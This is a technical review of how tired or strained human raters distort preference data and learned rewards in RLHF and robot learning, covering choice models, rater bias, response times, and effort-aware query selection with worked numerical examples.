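The experiment needs this many people because a moderate decline is hard to detect. Suppose raters agree with their own earlier answers 90% of the time when fresh and 85% of the time when tired. Researchers would need about 680 repeated judgements in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 repeats per person, that means 34 people for each break schedule. The design has 40 because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another, which raises the number needed somewhat.

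A short test the next morning would help separate fatigue from drift in the raters' standards. If raters agree with their first answers again after a night's sleep, fatigue probably caused the earlier disagreement. If they still disagree, and mostly in the same direction, their standards have probably changed, and longer breaks would not restore them.

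## How tired or overloaded raters distort the learned reward

If raters become less reliable over a long session, the damage to the reward model depends partly on how the training software interprets their mistakes. Most software uses some version of the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Suppose two answers are worth *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> to a rater. The probability that the rater picks A is then

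P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. At a β of 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their error rate falls toward zero. Raters also make more mistakes when the answers are close in value. With a β of 1, a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time if it is one point better and 95% of the time if it is three points better.

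This formula has no separate term for mental effort, so a lower β is the only way to represent a rater who is too tired to check a calculation or who has to steer a robot with an awkward joystick.

### How much one label is worth

A lower β makes each label less informative. Suppose one answer is a point better than the other, and before anyone rates them the odds are even as to which. If raters pick the better answer with probability *p*, a label carries

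1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information, where one bit would settle the question completely.

| β | Better answer chosen | Information per label | Labels needed to match one label at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits | about 11 |

The drop in accuracy understates how much information is lost. When β falls from 2 to 1, accuracy drops by only 15 percentage points, but getting the same information takes about three times as many labels. If resting for half of every hour kept a rater's β at 2 instead of 1, she would produce half as many labels but about one and a half times as much information. These values of β are invented, so the example can't justify a particular break schedule, but it shows why labels per hour is a poor measure of a rater's output.

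### One β for everyone

Software that uses a single β gives equal weight to labels from fresh and exhausted raters, and to easy and hard judgements. This can distort the reward even if every mistake is random, because β and the reward gap appear in the formula only as a product. The software therefore can't distinguish a weak preference from an unreliable rater using choices alone.

Suppose raters value a point of warmth and a point of accuracy in a chatbot's answers equally, at 1 each. Warmth is easy to judge, so their β is 2 when two answers differ only in warmth. Checking facts is tiring, so their β is 0.5 when the answers differ only in accuracy. If the difference is one point, they choose the warmer answer 88% of the time and the more accurate one 62% of the time. Software that assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate that a point of warmth is worth 2 and a point of accuracy 0.5.

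If one answer is one point warmer and one point less accurate than another, the raters value the two equally, but the reward model scores the warmer one 1.5 points higher. Training will therefore push the chatbot towards warmer, less accurate answers. More labels from the same raters would not correct this, because they would only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise.

### Feedback types in one formula

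Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the choice model to many other kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour that has a reward. For the owner of the household robot, the translations look like this:

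| Feedback | Options open to the owner | Behaviour that the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two videos | The video she picks |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The way she shows |
| Correction by pushing the arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit her push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | What it had done so far, followed by standing still |
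| Scolding | Praise or scolding | What she had expected it to do instead |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that fits her words |

The probability that she chooses option *c* from the set *C* is

P(*c*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. To combine several pieces of feedback, the software multiplies their probabilities, and Jeon and colleagues allow each piece its own β. Metz et al. later used the same framework to describe their six types of simulated feedback.

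Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from satisficing. If all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best option by ε on average, the formula describes her choices with the fewest additional assumptions. A larger ε means a lower β. This fits a tired rater who settles for a good-enough answer, although we can't tell from the derivation how quickly ε grows with fatigue.

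The framework depends on a correct guess about which options the person had. A joystick user may wobble even in the best demonstration she can give with those controls. If the software assumes that she could have chosen any path, it will infer that she prefers to wobble. Lowering β gives the whole demonstration less weight, but it doesn't separate the wobbles caused by the joystick from the movements she intended.

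### Fitting β to each type of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to estimate β from data instead of using a default of 1. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared routes across a grid of coloured squares, or stopped a robot partway. Each simulated person first gave feedback based on reward functions already given to the software, which found the β that best explained that person's mistakes. The software then used this β to learn an unknown reward from five further pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the default and about as well as the true value.

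Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a tired rater with a β of 0.5 compares the same two answers twice and picks the worse one both times, which happens 14% of the time if the answers are one point apart. Each label multiplies the odds by e<sup>β</sup>, where β is the value the software assumes. If that value is 0.5, the odds in favour of the worse answer become 2.7 to 1, which a few good labels can reverse. If it is 2, the odds become 55 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side without a good estimate.

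They also tried the method on simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted β helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than software that was given the exact bias.

The study included only seven real people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped. Fitting β improved what the software learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This supports using a separate β for each feedback type, though seven people and a toy task can't show what the values should be elsewhere.

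Calibration would be difficult for many real tasks because it requires people to judge by a standard that someone else has given them. A person can easily pretend that blue squares are worth two points, but would find it much harder to pretend to have someone else's taste in poetry. Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β once for each feedback type, so it couldn't fall during a session. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of human feedback should vary during an interaction, as well as between people and settings.

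### Random and systematic error

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion as one cause of poor labels and propose a simple model of it. An annotator either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. If she is careful for a share η of items, and careful people prefer A with probability *p*, she picks A with probability

η*p* + (1 − η)/2.

Random guesses pull the probability that a rater picks the right answer towards 50% but never past it, so with enough labels the majority still favours the right answer. If tired raters take a shortcut that always favours the same kind of answer, the majority can favour the wrong one.

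Suppose careful raters prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, because it contains a useful warning. Each rater is careless on 30% of items. The table compares several things she might do when careless, assuming that raters make their choices independently:

| What the rater does when careless | Chance that one label favours the longer answer | Chance that most of 101 labels do |
|---|---|---|
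| Nothing (she is always careful) | 60% | 98% |
| Flips a coin | 57% | 92% |
| Picks the answer shown first, in random order | 57% | 92% |
| Picks the shorter answer | 42% | 5% |

A habit of picking the first answer is systematic, but the software can turn it into a random error by shuffling the order. It can't do this for length, because shuffling doesn't change which answer is shorter. In the last row, adding labels lowers the chance of being right from 42% with a single label to 5% with the majority of 101. A reward model trained on many such pairs would also learn to score short answers higher, even ones that nobody had rated. A tired rater who assumes that longer answers are more thorough would cause the opposite error.

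### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that psychological strain could cause a systematic error of this kind. They propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This hypothesis concerns distress more than mental effort, and the paper presents a plan for testing it but no results.

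The mathematics would apply equally to tiredness. If a share *f* of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the average probability changes by *f*δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a δ of 0.15, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. The reward model then scores the favoured answer higher by

log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

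The final stage of training can amplify this small advantage. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting behaviour, and λ is the strength of that penalty. In the ideal case, a reward advantage of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δ*r*/λ). If λ is 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 makes those odds 3.3 times as high.

Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. These raters provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes estimates of the bias much less precise, though it doesn't change the size of the bias. Raters who share the same bias will also agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement would miss it.

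The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen.
- The resulting chatbots are especially validating when users are distressed or lonely, and behave normally when users ask neutral questions.
- Chatbots trained with different groups of raters differ most in their answers to messages about trauma.
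- Affected chatbots spend more of an answer on validation and less on suggesting help or solutions.
- When a message falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected chatbots refuse less often and offer more support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it would require companies' private records. The proposed audit therefore examines chatbots' answers instead. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. Software then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user and how often it recommends professional help.

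A planned pilot would apply these measures to three versions of the openly available language model Tulu 3 8B, saved after successive stages of training. The pilot can show whether the measures are reliable, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it can't show whether tired or distressed people caused any effects it finds. GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tulu's training.

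The second prediction is also weak evidence for the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast it with a chatbot that becomes equally warm on every topic, but well-rested raters would presumably also want more comfort for a grieving user than for someone asking about train times. Following the same raters through their shifts would be a much better test. To test the effect of mental effort, a company could randomly assign pairs of answers and check whether its raters choose short answers more often in the sixth hour than in the first. This would require only timestamps and anonymous rater codes.

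### Judgements that change

People often contradict their own earlier ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people scored chatbot answers or harmful requests on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, one person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of score pairs for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

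In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters were also stricter, giving harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that filtering improves the verdicts. Part of the relationship could come from the scale, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent even without reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

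*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency more directly. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about the person and one without. Ten returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance.

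Neither study isolated mental effort as a cause. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the contradictions, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. But someone can pass an easy check and still not think hard about a difficult item.

At a more basic level, the repeat test cannot distinguish a rater who is slightly unsure from one who sometimes answers at random. If a rater picks her usual favourite with probability *q* each time, she agrees with herself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 68% when *q* is 80%. She might reach 80% by considering every pair carefully and being slightly unsure each time, or by having firm preferences but flipping a coin 40% of the time. A break would help only in the second case.

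### Response times as a sign of preference strength

Response times might help to separate strong preferences from weak ones, and recording them takes no effort from the rater. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares two options, evidence builds up in her mind, with some random noise, until it reaches a boundary at +*a* or −*a* and she chooses. A larger reward gap *r* makes the evidence build up faster. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time as

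P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ar*)) and E[*T*] = *a* tanh(*ar*) / *r*.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 2*a*. In this theory, β therefore measures caution, or how much evidence a person wants before she decides. A tired rater who lowers her boundary will become faster and less accurate at the same time:

| Rater | Reward gap | Boundary *a* | Better answer chosen | Average time (arbitrary units) |
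|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, moderate preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Careful, strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hasty, moderate preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

A quick answer can mean either that the choice was obvious or that the rater was in a hurry. If the software assumes a boundary of 1 for everyone, adding response times can turn an underestimate for the hasty rater into an overestimate. From her choices alone, the software estimates a gap of 0.5, half the true value. When it also uses her response times, it divides her average choice (counting the better answer as +1 and the worse one as −1) by her average time and gets 2, twice the true value.

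Sawarni and colleagues developed a training method that tolerates errors in the estimated response times. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including image comparisons, it learned rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. They assumed that all users share the same reward function.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose one rater values answer A three points more than B, while two others value B one point more than A. On average, the raters value A a third of a point more, but with a boundary of 1 they choose it only 41% of the time. Collecting more choices won't fix this, because choices alone don't show how strongly the first rater prefers A. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if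 each anonymous rater answers only one question. Their method also did better than using choices alone on a real data set of decisions about sooner and later rewards.

The proof assumes that all raters share one boundary, but a mixture of fresh and tired raters would violate this assumption. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for unequal boundaries, and note that standard data sets for training chatbots don't yet record response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new type of rater from choices alone, and that response times solve this problem in theory. It also assumes that all raters have the same fixed boundary.

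The evidence from real ratings of chatbot answers is less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator, so that a naturally fast reader didn't appear to have strong opinions. On simulated choices, the method matched ordinary training with only 61–83% of the data. They then tried several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a data set with ratings from 227 crowd workers:

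| Sign of a strong preference | Result on MultiPref |
|---|---|
| Short response time | Performed poorly; not a useful signal |
| Annotator calls the preference "clear", not "slight" | 0.6 percentage points better on a separate benchmark, not statistically significant |
| The four annotators agree | 3.0 percentage points better on the same benchmark |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because the annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other fields. If so, a simpler task might give better results. Their method could also group judgements by work session. Comparing a rater's times only within the same hour would reduce the error from a gradual loss of caution, but not from lapses in concentration that last a few minutes.

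### "About equal" and confidence ratings

When two answers are almost equally good, forcing the rater to choose takes effort and produces a nearly random label. An "about equal" button avoids this, but the choice model then needs a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the Rao–Kupper version, in which an answer must be better by a margin α to win. With β and α both equal to 1, the predicted chance of a tie is 46% for two equally good answers and 10% when one is better by three points.

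*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties in training, but had no ties labelled by real people. It therefore can't show whether an "about equal" button saves effort or how people use it when they are tired. A tired rater might press it to avoid reading, and the reward model would learn that a good answer and a bad one are worth the same. A separate "can't tell" button would help distinguish uncertainty from a real tie, and the software could leave the "can't tell" responses out.

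Sawarni and colleagues point out that confidence ratings also add to the user's effort and complicate the interface, so they are a poor way to spare a tired rater. The extra click may still be worthwhile for difficult items, but the MultiPref result gives little reason to ask for a confidence rating every time.

### Dropping or down-weighting labels

Developers can also remove the labels they trust least. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference data sets, and say the usual responses include filtering the data and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs.

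Giving weak labels less weight wastes less information than discarding them. The repeat agreement of 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones would mean that people pick their usual favourite about 85% and 71% of the time. A strong preference then carries about 0.38 bits of information about which answer the person favours, and a slight one about 0.13. On these rough figures, a slight preference carries a third as much information as a strong one, which is a reason to count it less but still keep it.

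The main objection to filtering is that it can remove real disagreement. Liu and colleagues stress that preference labels usually have no single correct answer, because annotators can legitimately want different things. If 70% of raters like blunt medical advice and 30% like gentle advice, a filter that removes people who often disagree with the majority will exclude the 30%, however carefully they read. Using agreement as a sign of how strong a preference is, the most successful method on MultiPref, has a milder form of the same problem, because it treats a divisive question as one that nobody feels strongly about.

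Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators against their own earlier answers instead. This protects a minority with firm views, but it is unfair to people with moderate ones. Someone who honestly favors one answer 60% of the time will agree with herself on only 52% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin every time. A filter based on those repeats would leave mostly people with strong opinions. Easy hidden checks avoid this problem because undecided people can pass them too.

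## Choosing queries and feedback types under a limited effort budget

Better statistical methods can recover only part of the effort raters waste on poor questions. A system can also prevent some of that waste, because it chooses what to ask next and often which kind of feedback to request.

### Expected information gain

A robot that learns a reward from feedback usually keeps many guesses about what its owner wants, each with a probability. A useful question is one whose answer should narrow those guesses down. Its expected information gain is

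gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | preferences)],

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the robot. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the robot knew the owner's true preferences, averaged over the robot's guesses about them.

Suppose the household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants it to carry plates slowly or quickly, and considers both equally likely. It could show her any of three pairs of videos:

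| The two videos | Chance she picks the first if she prefers slow / fast | Robot's uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves at 0.49 or 0.51 metres a second | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Arm moves at 0.2 or 0.8 metres a second | 95% / 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Plate arrives whole or in pieces | 99% / 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would rate the first two questions equally highly. But the owner can't tell 0.49 from 0.51, so whatever her taste, she would be guessing on the first question and the robot would learn nothing. Answering it would also take her more effort, since under the drift-diffusion model an equally cautious person takes about 64% longer to decide between two equally good options than between the options in the second question.

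### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed information gain as a replacement for a popular method called volume removal, which looks for the question expected to eliminate the most guesses. With two options, volume removal gives a question the score

1 − P(first)² − P(second)²,

where the probabilities are the robot's overall predictions. The score peaks at 0.5 when the robot finds both answers equally likely, so the first two questions in the table tie. Two copies of the same video would also get the top score. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on a different one.

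In a test of both methods, 15 participants taught a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 taught a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, and rated after each one how easy it was to choose. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks (*p* < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions (*p* < 0.05).

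This is good evidence that a system can choose questions that are both easier and more informative, but volume removal was a weak baseline because it favors questions whose options are hard to choose between. In the accompanying simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. Ease of choosing is also only one part of mental effort. Two long chatbot answers may differ so clearly that the choice is obvious, yet still take five minutes to read.

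Easy questions can also mislead people into thinking that a robot has not understood something it has learned, according to later research cited in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). An owner who believes this may keep teaching longer than she needs to.

Telling people what the robot needs to know can also help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the feature it is unsure about before it requests another demonstration. Merker and colleagues object that another demonstration burdens someone who has already struggled to convey that feature, so they use comparisons that target the feature instead. In simulation, their method outperformed standard query selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

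### Costs and when to stop

To account for effort, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when every question's net value is negative. The cost could reflect the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. But in their experiments, the users were simulated and the cost came from a formula that favoured pairs of options differing mainly in one respect, such as speed.

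The proof of the stopping rule assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance. But a question that isn't worth the effort of answering on its own may make the next one much more valuable. For example, the answer to "Is this about the kitchen or the bathroom?" may tell the robot little, but it lets the robot ask about the right shelf. The rule also assumes that the effort of answering a question doesn't change over time. If the effort is high because the owner is tired, the robot should stop for now and try again after a break.

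### INQUIRE: choosing the type of feedback

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, extended information gain to the choice between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and binary ratings. Their software puts all four on one scale by translating every possible answer into behaviours that the person accepts and behaviours that she rejects:

| Feedback | Accepted | Rejected | Assigned cost | Natural log of cost |
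|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The behaviour she shows | All other sampled behaviours | 20 | 3.0 |
| Correction | Her corrected version | The robot's version | 15 | 2.7 |
| Comparison | The video she picks | The other video | 10 | 2.3 |
| Thumbs-up | The behaviour in the video | All other sampled behaviours | 5 | 1.6 |
| Thumbs-down | All other sampled behaviours | The behaviour in the video | 5 | 1.6 |

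The software then repeats five steps:

1. It samples many behaviours that are possible from the robot's current position, and many reward functions that might describe what the person wants.
2. For each type of feedback, it lists the possible questions and answers. It estimates the probability of an answer under each reward function with the usual choice model, as the accepted behaviours' share of the total exp(β · reward) of the accepted and rejected behaviours.
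3. It calculates the expected information gain of every question and keeps the best question of each type.
4. It divides each of these gains by the logarithm of the type's cost and asks the question with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to everything the person has said so far and updates the reward functions.

The logarithm in the fourth step considerably reduces the influence of differences in effort. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a binary rating but needs to be only 1.9 times as informative to be chosen. The result also depends on the units. If effort were measured in minutes and a developer converted it to seconds, 20 and 5 would become 1,200 and 300, and a demonstration would need to be only 1.2 times as informative. Dividing by the effort itself would avoid this problem.

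The translation of a thumbs-up is also questionable, because it has the same accepted and rejected behaviours as a demonstration. The software therefore learns that the behaviour was the person's favourite, when she may only have meant it was good enough.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including controlling a lunar lander and arranging pizza toppings, with up to 20 questions each. When it did not account for the effort of answering, it usually requested one demonstration and then comparisons. In a more abstract problem without demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then comparisons. When it did account for effort, it asked for more binary ratings. On average, it learned more accurately than systems that used one type of feedback or a fixed sequence, and it learned more for a given amount of effort. Its advantage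 was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would largely repeat the first.

Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the effort values themselves, as an example, rather than measuring them in people. The values don't match the lunar lander experiment by Koppol and colleagues, in which people found demonstrating no more effortful than giving a thumbs rating. The simulated teacher always answered perfectly, and the software used the same β for all four feedback types. INQUIRE therefore shows how to use effort values once someone has them, but not that its choices would reduce a real person's effort.

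### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

INQUIRE mostly ended up using demonstrations first and comparisons later, an order that earlier researchers had built in by hand. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and then comparisons to refine it. A comparison of two options gives at most one bit of information, so finding the right region of possible rewards by comparisons alone is slow. A demonstration gives much more information at once but includes the person's mistakes with the controls.

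In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration:

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Comparisons needed after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 10 |
| Lunar lander | 35 | 10 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 | 10 |

More demonstrations didn't always help. With the robot arm, the hardest of the three to demonstrate well, three demonstrations worked worse than one because they led the software to put too much weight on a wrong estimate. Another simulation suggests that asking people to rank options can get more from each question with less effort. The robot learned as well when the simulated person ranked three options as when the person picked the best of five, so a real person would have two fewer videos to watch.

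In the user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training and preferred that system (*p* = 0.02 for both), but they did not rate it as significantly easier (*p* = 0.297). The software took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so people spent about 11 minutes waiting. The study also used volume removal, and one participant found it hard to work out what the comparisons were about. Batching queries can shorten the wait. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, trains a reward model for chatbot answers on 50 queries at a time.

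Bıyık, Losey and colleagues later proved that, under their model, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as any other order. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, while the robot can tailor its comparisons to what it has already learned. In simulations, starting with demonstrations gave a consistent but small gain. Tiredness, which the proof ignores, probably strengthens the case for early demonstrations when the controls are awkward. The team notes that when a robot can actively request several types of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative and how demanding each type is.

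*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations or corrections do. Comparisons can rank any two behaviours, whereas a demonstration shows only that one behaviour is at least as good as others from the same starting point. This result need not contradict the order above, because the proof concerns what all possible comparisons could establish together, and a person with an hour to spare can answer only a few of them.

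Combining every type of feedback does not reliably match the best single type. Metz et al. averaged the predictions of six reward models, each trained on a different type of simulated feedback. In one running task, the combination matched the best single type, but in another it did no better than the average type. Ratings and comparisons lost much of their accuracy as the researchers added noise, while descriptions were more robust. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen types worked better than all six. However, each reward model had 10,000 pieces of feedback, so the experiment can't show which types to choose when a person can give only 40.

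### Annotating only part of a recording

A system can also limit how much of each item a person has to judge. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who watched recordings of their own video game play and continuously marked how excited they had felt. The software predicts where excitement rose or fell, asks the player to annotate clips of at least five seconds around those moments, and fills in the rest with straight lines. The task resembles marking good and bad moments in a robot video, although the study did not involve reward learning.

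Each of the 25 participants annotated one two-minute game in full, one with PREFAB, and one with a version of PREFAB that previewed each clip once before annotation. Only the version with previews had significantly lower mental and physical workload than full annotation, measured on five-point scales. Sixteen participants liked it best, while 12 named PREFAB without previews as the worst. More than half of the clips were shorter than six seconds, and participants found it stressful to react to them without context.

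The easier version was not faster, because the clips covered about 68% of the recording on average and watching each one twice took about 136% of the recording's length. A system that chose methods by time alone would have rejected the one that people found least tiring. Participants rated annotations made with previews about as accurate as full annotations, although some found the straight lines unnatural.

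The previews may explain much of the benefit, since nobody tested full annotation with previews or pauses. Moon and colleagues used a single game and a mostly male sample, and their recordings were too short to show whether selective annotation delays fatigue. The prediction software also had to be trained on data from people who had annotated whole games, so the method saves effort overall only if many others use it.

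### A one-hour budget

One way to weigh minutes, information and effort together is to set the number of bits that the robot must learn to justify one point of effort. Suppose the owner has an hour to teach the robot to set the table, and has to use an awkward joystick for demonstrations. All the figures below are invented.

| Feedback | Minutes each | Bits each | Effort points each | Bits per minute | Effort per minute |
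|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4 | 3.2 | 12 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Comparison | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Thumbs rating | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The net value of a minute is

bits per minute − price × effort per minute.

If effort were free, the owner should give 15 demonstrations, for a total of 48 bits. Now suppose that the price rises every 20 minutes as she tires:

| Period | Price | Demonstration | Comparison | Thumbs rating | Best use of the period |
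|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 minutes | 0.05 | **0.65** | 0.55 | 0.38 | 5 demonstrations |
| 20–40 minutes | 0.2 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 20 comparisons |
| 40–60 minutes | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 40 thumbs ratings |

This mixed plan yields 36 bits, or 24 after a deduction for effort. An hour of comparisons also yields 36 bits, but only 21 after the deduction. The mixed plan takes more effort, 90 points against 60, but she does most of the hard work while she is fresh and effort has a lower weight. Fifteen demonstrations would be worth only 3 bits after the deduction. If the weight on effort rose to 0.8, even thumbs ratings would no longer be worth the effort and the session should end.

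The mixed plan could easily lose its advantage. If 20 minutes with the joystick tired the owner enough to raise the effort of each later thumbs rating from 0.2 to 0.3 and each later comparison from 0.5 to 0.6, the plan would yield 21 bits, the same as comparisons alone. The example also assumes that the fifth demonstration is as informative as the first. If each one after the first added only half as much, the best plan would be one demonstration, 36 comparisons and 40 thumbs ratings. This plan starts with a demonstration followed by comparisons, the order that Palan and colleagues recommend.

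### Prices that fit the person

The main objection to such a table is that effort depends on the person, the task and the interface. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, people found a joystick far more mentally demanding than guiding the robot arm by hand. If guiding the arm by hand cut the effort of a demonstration in the example from 3 points a minute to 1, demonstrations would be the best choice for the whole hour. A company that copied the joystick figures would ask its customers for 20 comparisons and 40 ratings they didn't need to give.

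One reply is to treat the table as a starting guess and correct it during the session, using response times and an occasional one-question effort rating. Suppose the software gives its initial estimate of 3 points a minute the same weight as four ratings. The owner guides the arm through five demonstrations and rates each one at 1, after conversion to the same units. The new estimate is

(4 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 9 ≈ 1.9 points a minute.

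With an effort weight of 0.2, a minute of demonstrating now yields about 0.42 bits after subtracting the effort penalty, just above the 0.40 for comparing, so the software requests more demonstrations. Five ratings take her less than a minute.

Response times are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that using them alongside choices made learning significantly faster in simulations based on three real data sets. But the response times measured strength of preference, not effort. A slow answer could mean that the owner has only a weak preference, the videos are confusing or she is tired. This ambiguity matters less for choosing the next question than for learning the reward, because in all three cases another question like the last one would yield little for the effort it takes.

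Fast answers are a bigger problem. If the owner stops watching the videos and clicks at random, her comparisons will seem easy, and software that relied on response times would request more of them unless hidden checks exposed the guessing. None of the systems described here uses response times to adjust its effort estimates during a session, so the approach is plausible but untested.
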